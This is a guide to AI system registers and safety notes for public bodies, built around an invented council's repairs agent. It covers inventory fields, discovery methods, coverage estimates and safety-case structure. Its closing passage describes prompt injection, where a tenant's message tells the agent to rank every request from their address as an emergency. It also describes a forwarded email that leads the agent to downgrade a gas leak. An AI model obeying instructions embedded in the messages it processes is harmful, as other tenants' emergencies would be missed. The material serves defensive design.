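It is best to record the owner as both a named person and a post. The record for the Cabinet Office's *Assist*, a writing tool for government communicators, gives only the post, "Head of GCS AI Products", which stays correct when the postholder leaves. The example in the Australian template, "Sarah Chen, Customer Success Manager", also gives a name, which makes it easier to act on in an emergency.

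*The AI inventory is the EU AI Act artefact most teams underestimate*, an Information Age article by the founder of a compliance business, recommends a separate "evidence owner" to request and keep a system's records. This is a good idea where the system owner is too senior to chase a vendor for a test report. In a small organisation, one person will probably fill both roles.

Each added field makes staff more likely to leave the form half empty or avoid it. AI Forum New Zealand recommends a simple spreadsheet with few fields, and a low-risk system doesn't need all twelve. Crisil's *Model governance and model inventory management under E-23* (2026), a summary for banks, describes a short entry for every model (identifier, description, risk rating, owner, developer and origin) and a longer one where the risk is more than negligible. OSFI's own definition would let a bank leave negligible-risk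 models out of the inventory. Keeping a short entry is safer, because nobody can check a decision that a system is harmless if the system isn't recorded.

Where staff don't know something, they should write "unknown" and the date they asked. A blank could mean that the vendor refused to answer, that the question doesn't apply, or that someone didn't finish the entry.

### Why the underlying model needs its own field

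A disclosure in November 2026 showed that ten of the Cabinet Office's eleven AI tools ran on models from US companies. A list of direct suppliers would not have revealed this. The external suppliers field in the record for Assist lists four companies, all with British company numbers. None is a major model developer, so searching that field for American AI companies would find nothing, whichever model the tool used.

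A developer's nationality matters if its government can restrict access to its models. In July 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited US restrictions on Anthropic's latest models, and later limits on access to OpenAI's, as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, looked to better funding for start-ups and more British-made technology as remedies. A council can do little about either, but it can find out which of its services would stop if a model became unavailable.

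The Cabinet Office figure is easy to over-read. It does not mean that the ten tools are unsafe or that anyone is about to cut them off. Nor does it show how hard they would be to move, which depends on whether the ten rely on one developer or several, and on whether each tool could run on another model. A useful entry therefore contains the developer, the model name and version, the company that hosts it, and whether the vendor offers an alternative. (A full parts list for the system, known as a bill of materials, belongs with the vendor's disclosures.)

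Being able to switch models makes a tool easier to recover if one model fails, but it also makes the tool harder to assure. If users can choose among four models, as they might in something like Redbox, testing one reveals little about the other three. The register should list all four, and the evidence should show which of them somebody has tested. Each entry should give the model's version on a stated date and note whether the vendor can change it without warning. "Latest version" is not adequate, because it refers to a different model after every update.

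The same field helps when something goes wrong. If the landlord finds that its repairs agent ignores the second half of long messages, it can look up every other system that uses the same model and try a long message on each. The fault may be in the agent's own software rather than the model, but checking takes only minutes with the list.

### Extra fields for agents

A chatbot's wrong answer usually has no effect until a person acts on it, whereas an agent can act on its own mistake. In *A decision-rights register for AI agents in private capital firms*, Coney argues that a policy can repeatedly require human oversight without specifying who provides it, at what point in the process, or what they should check. Coney proposes a register of which AI systems can make decisions and who reviews and approves them. Coney runs a consultancy and writes about investment firms, but a landlord faces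 the same problem.

An agent's register entry should answer these questions as well as the standard ones:

- **Decide:** which decisions can it make without approval, and which must it pass to a named post?
- **Spend:** how much can it commit on one transaction, and how much in a day?
- **Send:** whom can it contact, and does anyone read the message first?
- **Delete or change:** which records can it alter, and can staff restore them?
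- **Extend:** who can give it access to more software or raise its limits?
- **Stop:** who can switch it off at any hour, how do they do it, and what happens to unfinished work?

The answers should describe what the software allows, which may be more than the agent's instructions allow. If the repairs agent is instructed never to book a job above £500 but its account can approve £5,000, the answer should be £5,000. An agent can misread an instruction, and an outsider may be able to manipulate it into ignoring one. A limit in the booking system is much harder to bypass.

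A limit on each transaction does not limit total spending. The invented agent receives about 110 requests on an average day. If it booked a £500 job for every one, it would commit £55,000 in a day without exceeding the limit on any single job. A daily cap would prevent this, but an agent that reached its cap at four in the afternoon could not book anyone for a gas leak at five, so requests above the cap have to go to a person.

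The entry should name a post that is staffed at all hours and whose holder can switch the agent off. Naming "IT" is not enough if the IT team only works office hours. The entry should also give the exact step for switching the agent off, such as disabling its login, and the manual procedure that replaces it. Disabling the login stops new bookings, but contractors will still turn up for incorrect bookings already made unless somebody cancels them.

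### Sorting systems by risk, and what it costs

Most organisations can't examine every system thoroughly, so they sort uses into tiers and spend most of their effort on the highest. The Australian template has three results, "normal", "elevated" and "unacceptable". The last is useful because some uses shouldn't go ahead at all. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, one of the criteria that bring a use under Australian federal policy concerns a system's use, misuse or failure. This criterion is a better basis for tiering than asking staff whether a system feels risky, because two people can check each other's answers.

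Once an organisation has ruled out prohibited uses, six questions are enough to sort the rest. A "yes" to any of the first three puts a use in the high tier:

1. If the system were wrong, unavailable or misused, could someone be injured, or lose their home, their job or a large sum of money?
2. Does it decide, or heavily influence, whether a person gets an important service or how long they wait for it?
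3. Do its permissions allow it to make payments, delete records or do anything else that is hard to undo?

If all three answers are "no", a "yes" to any of the next three makes the use medium, and anything left is low:

4. Does it handle sensitive personal data, such as details of health or debt?
5. Does it communicate directly with people outside the organisation?
6. Can it change anything in other software?

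An answer of "don't know" should count as "yes" until somebody finds out. People should also answer as if the controls had failed, an approach similar to OSFI's concept of inherent risk. Otherwise an owner can argue that the repairs agent is low-risk because staff check its work, and the council would then not have to test whether they do. Someone other than the owner should confirm the tier, because choosing a low one saves the owner a lot of work.

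Suppose an organisation has 80 systems and gives each one the tier of its riskiest use. It allows one hour for each of 60 low-tier systems, two days for each of 15 medium ones and 15 days for each of five high ones. With a working day of seven and a half hours, the total is:

60 hours (8 days) + 30 days + 75 days = 113 person-days

This is about half a year's work for one person, and two-thirds of it is spent on five systems. Treating all 80 systems as high-tier would take 1,200 days. These times are illustrative, and an organisation should replace them with its own after doing the first few systems. They exclude finding unlisted systems and keeping entries up to date.

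Most of the fifteen days for one system are spent testing and talking to people who know the work. The written part can also be substantial. Australian federal teams use an impact assessment tool with 12 sections, and guidance from the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) covers each one.

Small changes to the questions can change the total time considerably. If the fourth question covered all personal data instead of sensitive data, it would apply to nearly every tool that reads email. If 30 systems moved from low to medium as a result, the total would rise from 113 to 169 days, and most of the extra time would go on tools that could do little harm.

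Putting a high-risk system in the low tier saves almost 15 days, but it is more dangerous than the opposite mistake because the system gets only an hour's attention. Rechecking a random six of the 60 low-tier systems has only a one-in-ten chance of finding it. It is better to recheck the low-tier systems that can act in other software or whose "people affected" field mentions customers or tenants.

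### The repairs agent's entry

Here is how the invented landlord might fill in the register before switching its agent on. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Repairs agent, number 014 |
| Owner | Head of Repairs (name and mobile number); the IT manager looks after the login |
| Purpose | Use A: rank about 40,000 repair requests a year by urgency. Use B: book contractors. Not approved: guessing which tenants may sue |
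| People affected | Tenants, above all those behind about 400 emergencies a year; contractors |
| Vendor | The company that sells the agent; procurement holds the contract |
| Underlying model and version | Unknown. The vendor uses another company's model. Asked on 1 December 2026; no reply yet |
| Data | Tenants' messages and photos, addresses, phone numbers, some health details |
| Permissions and actions allowed | Own login. Will be able to set priorities, book approved contractors and text appointment times to tenants. Cannot pay invoices, close requests or delete records |
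| Spending limits | £500 a job and £20,000 a day, set in the booking software; anything above goes to the duty officer |
| Who can extend its permissions | Head of Repairs, in writing |
| Human review point | Staff read every request marked routine within an hour; two people do this out of hours |
| Who can stop it | Duty officer, at any hour, by disabling the login; staff then rank and book by hand |
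| Risk tier | High for both uses |
| Status | Pre-deployment. Runs on old requests only; booking is switched off |
| Evidence held | Vendor's test, 99% of requests sorted correctly, version not stated. No test by the council and no safety note yet |
| Last review | 4 December 2026 |

The answer to the first question is "yes" for booking contractors, because if a booking fails after the agent has correctly identified a gas leak, nobody comes. A hurried owner might still put booking in the medium tier because it looks like clerical work.

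The review point is on the routine requests because any emergency the agent missed would be among them. A reviewer who approved only the requests marked urgent would never see it. If the agent sorted everything correctly, there would be about 108 routine requests a day, which would take just under an hour to read at 30 seconds each. The council has the staff time for that. If it later decides that it doesn't, it will have to change the entry and find another way to catch what the agent misses.

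Two of the entries are enough to keep booking switched off for now. The council doesn't know which model it would rely on, and its only test result provides almost no evidence about emergencies.

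## Finding every system and checking that the register is complete

The invented council landlord can fill in an entry for its repairs agent because several people at the council helped buy it. Other systems are harder to find. A software update may have added the button that summarises complaints, a surveyor may pay for a chatbot with a council card, and housing officers may be pasting tenants' emails into a free tool on their own phones. No single search would find all of these, so the council has to run several and compare the results.

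### Where to look

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and expense records | Paid tools, with a supplier and someone who approved the payment | Free tools; AI features in software the organisation already pays for |
| Login and network records | AI services that staff reach from work accounts or devices | Personal phones; AI running inside an approved product |
| Software settings | AI features that an administrator can switch on or off | Whether anyone uses them; software that the IT team doesn't manage |
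| Code repositories | In-house software that sends requests to a model | Spreadsheets, personal scripts and the vendor's own code |
| Staff surveys | What people do with AI, on any device | Tools that people forget, don't recognise as AI or won't admit to |
| Amnesties | Unapproved tools, and the reasons people chose them | Tools used by anyone who doesn't trust the promise |

Purchase records are usually the easiest place to start, because the finance team already keeps them. Someone can search the last two years of invoices, card payments and expense claims for the names of AI companies and products, then read through the remaining software suppliers by hand. A name search alone isn't enough, because a chatbot subscription bought through a phone's app store may appear only as a payment to Apple or Google.

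Searching for AI systems can be expensive if nobody organised the records for that purpose. In November 2025 someone asked the Scottish Government for a list of its AI suppliers, with costs and contract dates. Scottish Government's *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2026) records that the government refused because of the cost. Staff file information by subject, not by organisation name, so they would have had to search all of the government's records, which would have cost more than the legal limit of £600. The request was very broad (it included companies the government might deal with in future), and a list of current contracts might have been cheaper to produce. Such a list would be cheaper still if an organisation's buyers ticked a box marked "AI" whenever they placed an order for an AI system.

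The IT team can find tools for which the council was never invoiced. It can list the outside services staff have signed into with a work account, the apps they have allowed to read their mailbox or files, and the web addresses that work devices contact, then compare these with a list of known AI services. It should also list every account held by software rather than a person, since an agent may have one. Steady traffic to a model developer at three in the morning probably comes from an automated system. Because these checks involve monitoring staff, the council should take data protection advice, tell staff beforehand, and look only at which services they use, not what they type.

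A licence shows that someone can use a tool, but not whether they use it. Northern Ireland's Department for Infrastructure has given the fuller version of Microsoft Copilot to 109 staff and a simpler version to everyone, but it holds no information on individual use, according to the minister's answer in Patsy McGlone's *AQW 45093/22-27* (2026). Licence records would also omit the AI features built into the Google and Bing search engines, which the minister mentioned in the same answer.

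To find AI features inside existing software, an administrator has to open the settings of each major product and note which features are on, and for whom. Someone has to repeat this after large updates because a vendor may switch a new feature on by default. Checking the settings is the most reliable way for the landlord to discover the complaints button, which has no invoice or login of its own.

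Organisations that write software should also search their code for the names of model developers' software libraries, the web addresses of the developers' services, and the keys that programs use to access those services. A match shows only that the code exists. To find out whether anyone runs it, the searcher can check whether the key is still generating charges. The landlord may have little code, but an analyst's script that sorts tenants' complaints overnight would count, and it may be in a personal folder that this search doesn't cover.

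### Asking the people who use it

Companies that sell detection software publish figures on unapproved AI use, and they benefit if the figures are alarming. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a more independent survey by FutureScot, a publication about technology in Scottish public services. Of the 130 public sector staff surveyed, 21% used personal, unapproved AI tools for work at least occasionally. Among those who said their organisation's rules were clear and well communicated, almost one in five still did.

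One survey respondent in education said of the approval policy that "everyone does stuff that hasn't been approved". But the survey covered only 130 people, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. People willing to answer 63 questions about AI may also use it more than their colleagues, and some of those breaking the rules probably didn't say so. A council therefore can't use the survey to work out its own rate of unapproved use, but the results are a good reason not to treat a ban as evidence that staff aren't using unapproved AI.

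The survey also found that 20 of the 118 respondents who had approved tools chose not to use them. One specialist said that their agency blocks every AI tool except Copilot on work devices. Blocking may well reduce unapproved use, but it also moves some of the remaining use onto personal phones, where the network records no longer show it, so an IT team could mistake a drop in recorded use for success.

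A council that runs its own survey should ask about tasks, because people may not know that a product contains AI. It will find more systems by asking "Does any software you use write, summarise, rank, predict or recommend something for you?" than by asking "Do you use AI?" The council should also ask what the result is used for, because a housing officer who gets help wording a newsletter and one who gets help deciding whom to evict might both tick "drafting".

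An amnesty is a period, perhaps four weeks, in which staff can declare unapproved tools without punishment. The organisation needs to explain beforehand what the promise covers, including what happens if somebody has already put tenants' health details into a public chatbot. It then needs to decide quickly whether to approve, replace or stop each tool. If it bans everything staff declare, they will declare very little in the next amnesty. Staff's reasons for using unapproved tools are also useful. A local authority manager told FutureScot that they and others used ChatGPT or Claude for general research and wording because these worked better for such tasks, which suggests that approving a better tool might reduce unapproved use more than another reminder of the policy.

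### Estimating how many systems are missing

After several searches, the organisation still won't know how many systems it has missed. It can make a rough estimate by comparing the lists from two searches. Suppose it finds 60 systems through purchase records and 50 through login records, and 30 of them are on both lists. The organisation then knows of 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 systems.

Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. Here, the purchase records contain 30 of the 50 systems in the login records, or 60%. If they also contain 60% of all the organisation's systems, and that 60% amounts to 60 systems, the total must be 100:

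estimated total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

So about 20 systems are missing from both lists, and a register with all 80 known systems would have coverage of about 80%.

The result depends heavily on the overlap, as the table shows for the same lists of 60 and 50.

| Systems on both lists | Known systems | Estimated total | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 75 | 93% |
| 30 | 80 | 100 | 80% |
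| 20 | 90 | 150 | 60% |

The overlap can vary by a few systems by chance. For an overlap of 30, a standard formula gives a 95% range of roughly 84 to 115 systems in total, so reporting coverage as exactly 80% would be misleading.

The range also assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes a system neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This is probably false in most organisations. When the landlord buys software properly, IT often sets up work logins for it, so a system in the purchase records is more likely than average to be in the login records too. The lists then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too low and coverage look better than it is.

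Free tools on personal phones make this worse, since they have almost no chance of being on either list. If there were 40 of them, the true total would be 140, but the two lists and the estimate of 100 would stay the same. The organisation would believe it had found 80% of its systems when it had found 57%.

The estimate can also be too high if each searcher avoids the places the other is searching. If IT looked only for free tools because it assumed finance would find the paid ones, the lists would overlap very little and the formula would give a very high total. Missed matches also raise the estimate. An invoice may give the vendor's name while the login record gives the product's name, and someone has to notice that they refer to the same system. If the organisation missed five of the 30 matches, it would think it knew of 85 systems and estimate a total of 120. Both lists also need to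 cover the same period and use the same rule for what counts as one system.

Purchase and login records tend to find the same easily traced systems, so the estimate of 100 is best read as "probably at least 100". To test this with a different kind of search, the council could pick ten teams at random, sit with each for an hour, list every tool that drafts, ranks or predicts something, and check how many are in the register. A chatbot that every team uses will be counted ten times, so this measures the register's coverage of everyday use more than its coverage of systems. If the register contains far fewer than 80% of the tools listed, the two-list figure was too optimistic.

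### The US federal inventory

The US federal inventory is probably the largest public test of whether an organisation can list its own AI. It listed 3,611 uses in 2025, but published accounts disagree about how much it had grown since 2024. GovExec reported a 105% increase, from 1,757 uses. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported an increase of nearly 70%, which matches a 2024 total of 2,133. Smith (2026), in *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*, wrote that the total had more than doubled from 2,133, which is inconsistent because twice 2,133 is 4,266.

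The most likely explanation for the gap is that 1,757 was an early count and agencies later added another 376 uses. FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* supports this, reporting that the 2024 inventory "ultimately" included 2,133 uses. If that is right, 70% is the better figure because it compares two finished lists. The number of agencies is also uncertain. GovExec counted 56 for 2025, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 41.

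Neither growth figure measures how much more AI the government was using. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, more than a quarter of the government-wide increase from 2,133. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much, but that it had started reporting research and development uses it previously left out. Without NASA, the growth would be about 51%. The Department of Energy's count rose in 2023 after the department received a clearer definition of research, fell the next year, and then rose by 330% to 340.

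The count is also a poor measure of how many people use AI. OMB's deputy director for management said that more than three-quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025. A chatbot with 10,000 users may be a single entry in an agency's inventory, or may be missing from the main list because some agencies now list common commercial products separately.

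Labelling was uneven as well. Veterans Affairs marked 215 of its 367 uses as high-impact, almost half of the 445 high-impact uses across the government. NASA marked one of its 425, and said most of its systems were still in research. Some of this variation arises because agencies do different work, but they also had a reason to avoid the label. In early April 2026 they had to show that certain high-impact uses met minimum risk practices, or stop using them. Several agencies edited their inventories around that time, and some removed the high-impact label.

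The definition of "high-impact" made such changes easier because it covers uses that serve as the "principal basis" for a decision, whereas the previous administration's rule covered those that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 175 of those previously flagged as affecting rights or safety had become high-impact, while 32 had lost their special status. The 32 included systems for sorting threats at FBI field offices. In over half of the cases, the agency said the system was not the principal basis for a decision. The landlord's head of repairs could give the same reason for removing the repairs agent from the high tier, since staff read every request it marks routine, but the risk to tenants would not change.

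Brookings also found that over 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk management information. Listing a system therefore did not ensure that agencies recorded its safety work, even for the systems they considered most serious.

The inventory used to be worse. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of agencies' returns for the 2022 financial year. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and three said they had none. Only five of the 20 had given full information on every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as not stating whether a system was in use yet, and two had listed things they later decided were not AI. NASA was then one of the two agencies reporting the most uses, which makes its later drop to 18 and return to 425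 look even more like changes in how it counted.

The GAO compared the agencies' entries with what the rules required and recommended that the 15 agencies complete theirs. It didn't estimate how many uses agencies had left out, and neither did Brookings, which relied on what the agencies reported. So after several years of inventories and a formal audit, the share of federal AI uses that the inventories include is still unknown, even for the civilian uses that agencies are supposed to list. An auditor could begin to estimate it by going through one agency's payments to AI suppliers and checking how many of the systems it paid for appear in its inventory.

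### Britain's transparency records

The British government publishes records of some AI tools but does not count all of them. In February 2026, the minister Ian Murray was asked whether the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept or planned a register of AI systems across government. He pointed to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a standard form on which public bodies describe their tools (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). Eleven days later, in answer to a different question, Murray said that departments were using a growing number of AI tools but that no single compulsory process counted every one in operation, according to Parallel Parliament. He said that work under the government's AI action plan was making reporting more consistent.

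The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers only some of the systems that belong in a full register. It requires a record for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. The requirement applies to departments and to public bodies that provide frontline services, and starts when a tool reaches the pilot stage. It excludes an internal chatbot for IT support and a civil servant's use of Copilot to summarise meetings.

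Whether a tool needs a record depends more on the context than on the technology. A tool that turns handwriting into text needs no record if an archive uses it on old documents, but probably does if a department uses it on application forms, since it might misread some people's handwriting and affect their chances. The policy specifically includes tools that sort or score cases within a wider process. A government department that ran the repairs agent would have to publish a record, even though staff check the agent's work. For this purpose, the British wording is much better than the American "principal basis".

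The exemptions follow freedom of information law. A department can leave out details that would threaten national security or help people cheat the system, but it should normally publish the rest. It withholds the whole record only in the rare cases where it could not confirm that the tool exists. Under the policy, public bodies should also avoid using commercial confidentiality too broadly, and when inviting bids they should tell suppliers what will have to be published.

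Councils are encouraged but not required to use the standard, and some do. Camden Council has published a record for RentSense, which helps it identify tenants who are falling behind on rent, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Police forces are also outside the mandate, and only two police records had been published when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology answered an information request (*Response*).

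Making the standard compulsory for central government seems to have greatly increased publication. By May 2025 the repository held 59 records. The Government Digital Service had added 53 of them in the previous 12 months, so about six dated from when publication was voluntary. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) found that 37% of the government bodies answering its survey were already using AI. Many of their tools may have been out of scope, so the two numbers don't give a coverage rate, but six records were clearly a poor guide to which AI systems the government was using.

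The government enforces the standard mainly through its approval of technology spending. Murray said that a team requesting money for a tool within scope must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) is less strict. Only requests with a high risk rating or a certain level of scrutiny have to explain how they will comply, and a team that answers "no" must give its reasons but is not automatically refused. A spending check is still a good idea for a council because it reaches people when they want something, but it will miss free tools and features added under an existing contract.

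In November 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions answered a question that needs a more complete list. An MP had asked whether it used any open-weight model (one that its developer publishes for anyone to download and run) from a developer in China. The department replied that it did not, but didn't explain how it had checked (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). Such use would be hard to rule out from purchase records, since downloading a model can be free and a supplier can build one into a product under another name. The department would have to ask its suppliers and search its own code and servers.

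A register needs an entry for a chatbot but not for every document drafted with it, so gaps in central tracking of those documents matter less. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported that Britain's defence ministry leaves individual staff to verify information that AI generates.

### Scotland's compulsory register

Scotland chose a broader design. The Scottish Government's *Increasing AI transparency* announced that public bodies would have to register any use of AI, starting with government departments and extending to others in phases. *Record your AI system* says teams must record relevant systems when they are considering them, during development and in live use. Teams should also check the register before building a system, in case another body already has a similar one.

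Early registration lets people ask questions before anyone signs a contract or staff come to depend on a tool. But the register also collects ideas that never become systems, so somebody has to close those entries. The landlord could combine the two British approaches by registering every system internally as soon as a team seriously considers it, and publishing records only for systems that affect tenants.

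The Scottish register may be narrower than the announcement suggested. The Scottish Government told the person who asked about suppliers that bodies must record AI use that is "not being centrally delivered", or that is still in development. If office assistants such as Copilot count as centrally delivered, the register could leave out the most widely used AI in the Scottish public sector. In the FutureScot survey, 94 of the 98 people who used approved tools used Copilot.

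The register also began with what the Scottish AI Alliance called a modest number of systems, and the Alliance hoped that publicity would bring others to light. The head of the Scottish Children's Reporter Administration, an early participant, said that registering had given the organisation access to advice on ethics, privacy and rights. That comment comes from the government's own announcement, but it makes sense that staff would be more likely to report a tool if they get help with it than if reporting only adds paperwork.

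### Signs that a register is failing

Anyone who takes over a register can check it for problems in an afternoon, before starting a new search. A register that is two or three years old and has no retired entries is suspicious. About 9% of the uses in the 2025 federal inventory were retired, which would be about seven entries in a register of 80. If there are none, either nobody tells the keeper when a system stops or somebody deletes the rows. The council can find out which by asking finance for the software contracts that ended last year.

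A register with no low-risk entries probably contains only the systems that procurement or the legal team forced people to declare. In the federal inventory, 88% of uses were not labelled high-impact. An organisation whose list consists entirely of serious systems has most likely missed the minor ones, and may also have missed serious ones that somebody assumed were minor. (This doesn't apply to ATRS records, which leave out most minor internal tools on purpose.)

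It is also a bad sign if the register names one person as the owner of every system, unless the organisation has only a few. The manager of a charity with six systems may really be responsible for all of them. But if the head of IT is the named owner of all 80 systems at a council, the form probably required a name and somebody copied the same one into every row. The quickest check is to choose five entries at random and ask the owner what each system does, who uses it and what changed most recently.

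Finally, someone should check when staff edit the register. ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* shows that this is easy to automate. Its software downloads Australian agencies' public statements about their AI use every day and stores each change. It has recorded 436 changes across 112 statements since 11 November 2025. The statements are not registers, and some changes may only correct typing errors, but the same technique works on a spreadsheet with a version history. If almost every edit falls in the two weeks before an annual return, staff are updating the register for the return, and the council can't rely on it during the rest of the year to find every system built on a model that has just been withdrawn.

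## Writing a safety note for one system

The register entry for the invented landlord's repairs agent puts both its uses in the high tier and records that nobody has written a safety note yet. Before anyone switches the agent on, somebody has to work out how it could hurt a tenant, what would prevent that, and how much risk would be left. The safety note sets out this reasoning in one place so that the manager who has to accept the risk can check it and disagree with it.

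A note has eight parts. They go in this order because each one relies on those above it.

| Part | What to write | For the repairs agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and excluded uses | What people may use the system for, and the tempting uses they must avoid | Ranking requests and booking contractors; not guessing which tenants may sue |
| Setting and users | Where it runs, who works with it, whom it affects and at what hours | Council tenants at all hours; two staff on duty out of hours |
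| Hazards | Each way in which that use could lead to harm | The agent ranks a gas leak as routine |
| Controls | What makes each hazard less likely or less harmful, and who carries it out | Staff read every routine request within an hour |
| Evidence | Tests and records that bear on the hazards and controls, with dates and versions | A vendor test that reveals almost nothing about emergencies |
| Remaining risk | What could still happen with the controls working, and how often | A number of missed emergencies a year |
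| Stop conditions | Measurable events that oblige someone to switch the system off, and what replaces it | Any emergency that gets past both the agent and the staff |
| Acceptance | The name, post and signature of the person who accepts the remaining risk, and the date | Director of Housing |

The excluded uses should be ones that staff might really try. For example, a housing officer could easily use the repairs agent's records to decide which tenants complain too much.

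Stop conditions need numbers, and the council should choose them before the system goes live, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a Duke University white paper on clinical AI tools, recommends setting safety thresholds in advance, planning how to pause the tool, and having another way of working ready. The landlord's fallback is for staff to rank and book by hand, which works only while enough of them are on duty and still remember how.

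The Duke paper also recommends two owners for each tool, one who knows the work and one who knows the technology, even when a vendor supplies it. A separate team should then review their plan, preferably with no members in common. The paper draws on a workshop and on conversations with hospital groups, vendors and regulators. It is a good guide to what experienced people consider sensible, but it has no data on whether these arrangements prevent harm.

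OMB's memorandum M-25-21 tells US agencies to give the job of accepting risk to accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level", and encourages them to pick people who answer for the results of the work. At the landlord, the Director of Housing is a better choice than the Head of Repairs, who might fit that description but also owns the agent and wants it to succeed. The director is close enough to repairs to understand the note and senior enough to refuse, or to pay for more staff if the controls need them. The chief executive would probably sign without reading it closely.

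The length should depend on the risk tier. These sizes are a rule of thumb:

| Tier | Length | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Two or three sentences in the register: the use, the main exclusion and whom to tell about problems | System owner |
| Medium | One or two pages, with all eight parts and perhaps three to five hazards | The owner's manager |
| High | Four to six pages, with the full list of hazards attached | A senior manager, after someone outside the project has reviewed the note |

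A high-tier note should have its exclusions, stop conditions and emergency phone number on the first page, because a duty officer will not read six pages at night. Deciding early which systems need the long version also helps. At Bryan Health, a hospital group that the Duke paper describes, five specialist groups have 12 questions each, and a central workgroup decides which proposed tools must be assessed against all 60.

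### The model from health care

Since 2009, English health care has had two standards for writing documents like this about its software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy them. Under both, the work is overseen by a clinical safety officer, who must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration. The landlord's equivalent would be an experienced gas or repairs engineer, not someone from IT.

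NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes the main documents. The hazard log lists every hazard the team considered, with its possible effect on patients, the controls and the final rating. The clinical safety case builds on the log, and a safety case report summarises the case.

A manufacturer can reuse one safety case for every customer, but each organisation that deploys the product has to assess it again in its own setting. The manufacturer may also leave some controls to the deployer. For example, it might deal with a hazard by assuming that hospital staff will double-check a result, which works only if the hospital knows about the assumption and has enough staff to do the checks. NHS guidance gives deploying organisations the right to request the manufacturer's report, partly so that they can find these controls. A council buying a repairs agent has no such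 right and would have to negotiate one.

*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol, contrasts two ways of arguing that a technology is safe. The first is to show that its makers followed the relevant technical standards. The second, which is usual in safety cases, is to show that people have understood all the relevant risks and dealt with them well enough. A safety note should take the second approach, because the landlord could not learn from a vendor's certificates how the agent responds to "the cooker is hissing".

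The current versions are DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, both from 2018. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the official listing for DCB0160, still listed the standard as active in July 2026. A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026.

Their legal force is weaker than many accounts suggest. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that organisations must "have regard to" the present versions, which usually leaves room to depart from a standard for a good reason, although NHS England's introduction to clinical safety calls compliance mandatory. Parliament has changed the underlying duty to "must comply" from July 2025 and extended it to IT suppliers from February 2026. NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use these stronger powers.

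The review also acknowledges that the standards do not adequately address AI. Focus groups in 2025 named AI governance as a gap and wanted stronger monitoring after a system goes live. The landlord can safely copy the structure of a hazard log, but will itself have to add the hazards specific to an AI agent.

### Finding the hazards

The English standards include the Structured What-If Technique, or SWIFT, in their list of methods. The MOD, Britain's defence ministry, describes it as structured brainstorming by a team of experienced people, with a checklist of questions so they don't miss anything. For the landlord, the team should include someone who handles repair requests by day, someone who handles them at night, a gas engineer, the IT manager and, if possible, a tenant. An afternoon is enough for a first attempt.

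They start by writing down each step of the work as people really do it. A tenant sends a message, the agent reads and ranks it, staff check the routine ones, the agent books a contractor, the contractor visits, and someone closes the job. At each step the team then asks what would happen if the output were wrong, late, missing, misused or trusted too much. Here are some answers for two of the steps:

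| What if the output is... | Ranking a request | Booking a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong? | A gas leak goes into the routine queue | A plumber turns up for an electrical fault |
| Late? | After a storm, requests wait three hours for a rank | The agent books an emergency visit for the next day |
| Missing? | A message that is only a photo gets no rank and appears in no queue | The booking fails without an error, and nobody comes |
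| Misused? | An officer uses the ranks to label tenants as time-wasters | Someone splits a large job in two to stay under the £500 limit |
| Trusted too much? | Staff skim the routine queue because the agent is usually right | The duty officer takes "booked" to mean "fixed" |

The "missing" row is easy to neglect because it is hard to notice when a system does nothing. OMB's memorandum counts an AI that "silently declines to take an action" among the ways risk can arise.

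An agent can cause harm outside its intended workflow, so the team should also ask what each permission in the register would let it do beyond its task. The repairs agent can text tenants, so it could promise a visit that nobody has arranged. It can also set priorities, so it could lower the priority of older requests to clear a backlog.

The team should also ask what would happen if an incoming message contained instructions. A language model receives both its instructions and the tenant's message as text, and it can confuse the two. Exploiting this deliberately is called prompt injection. For example, a tenant might write that the agent must treat every request from their address as an emergency, which would push other people down the queue. The confusion can also happen by accident. If a tenant forwards an old email in which a contractor wrote "all fixed, no visit needed", and adds at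 the top that the smell has come back, the agent might follow the contractor's line and rank the message as routine.

Telling the agent to ignore such instructions may help, but it is less reliable than the limits in the booking software. Reviewers should also see the tenant's original message instead of the agent's summary, because a misled agent will probably write a misleading summary.

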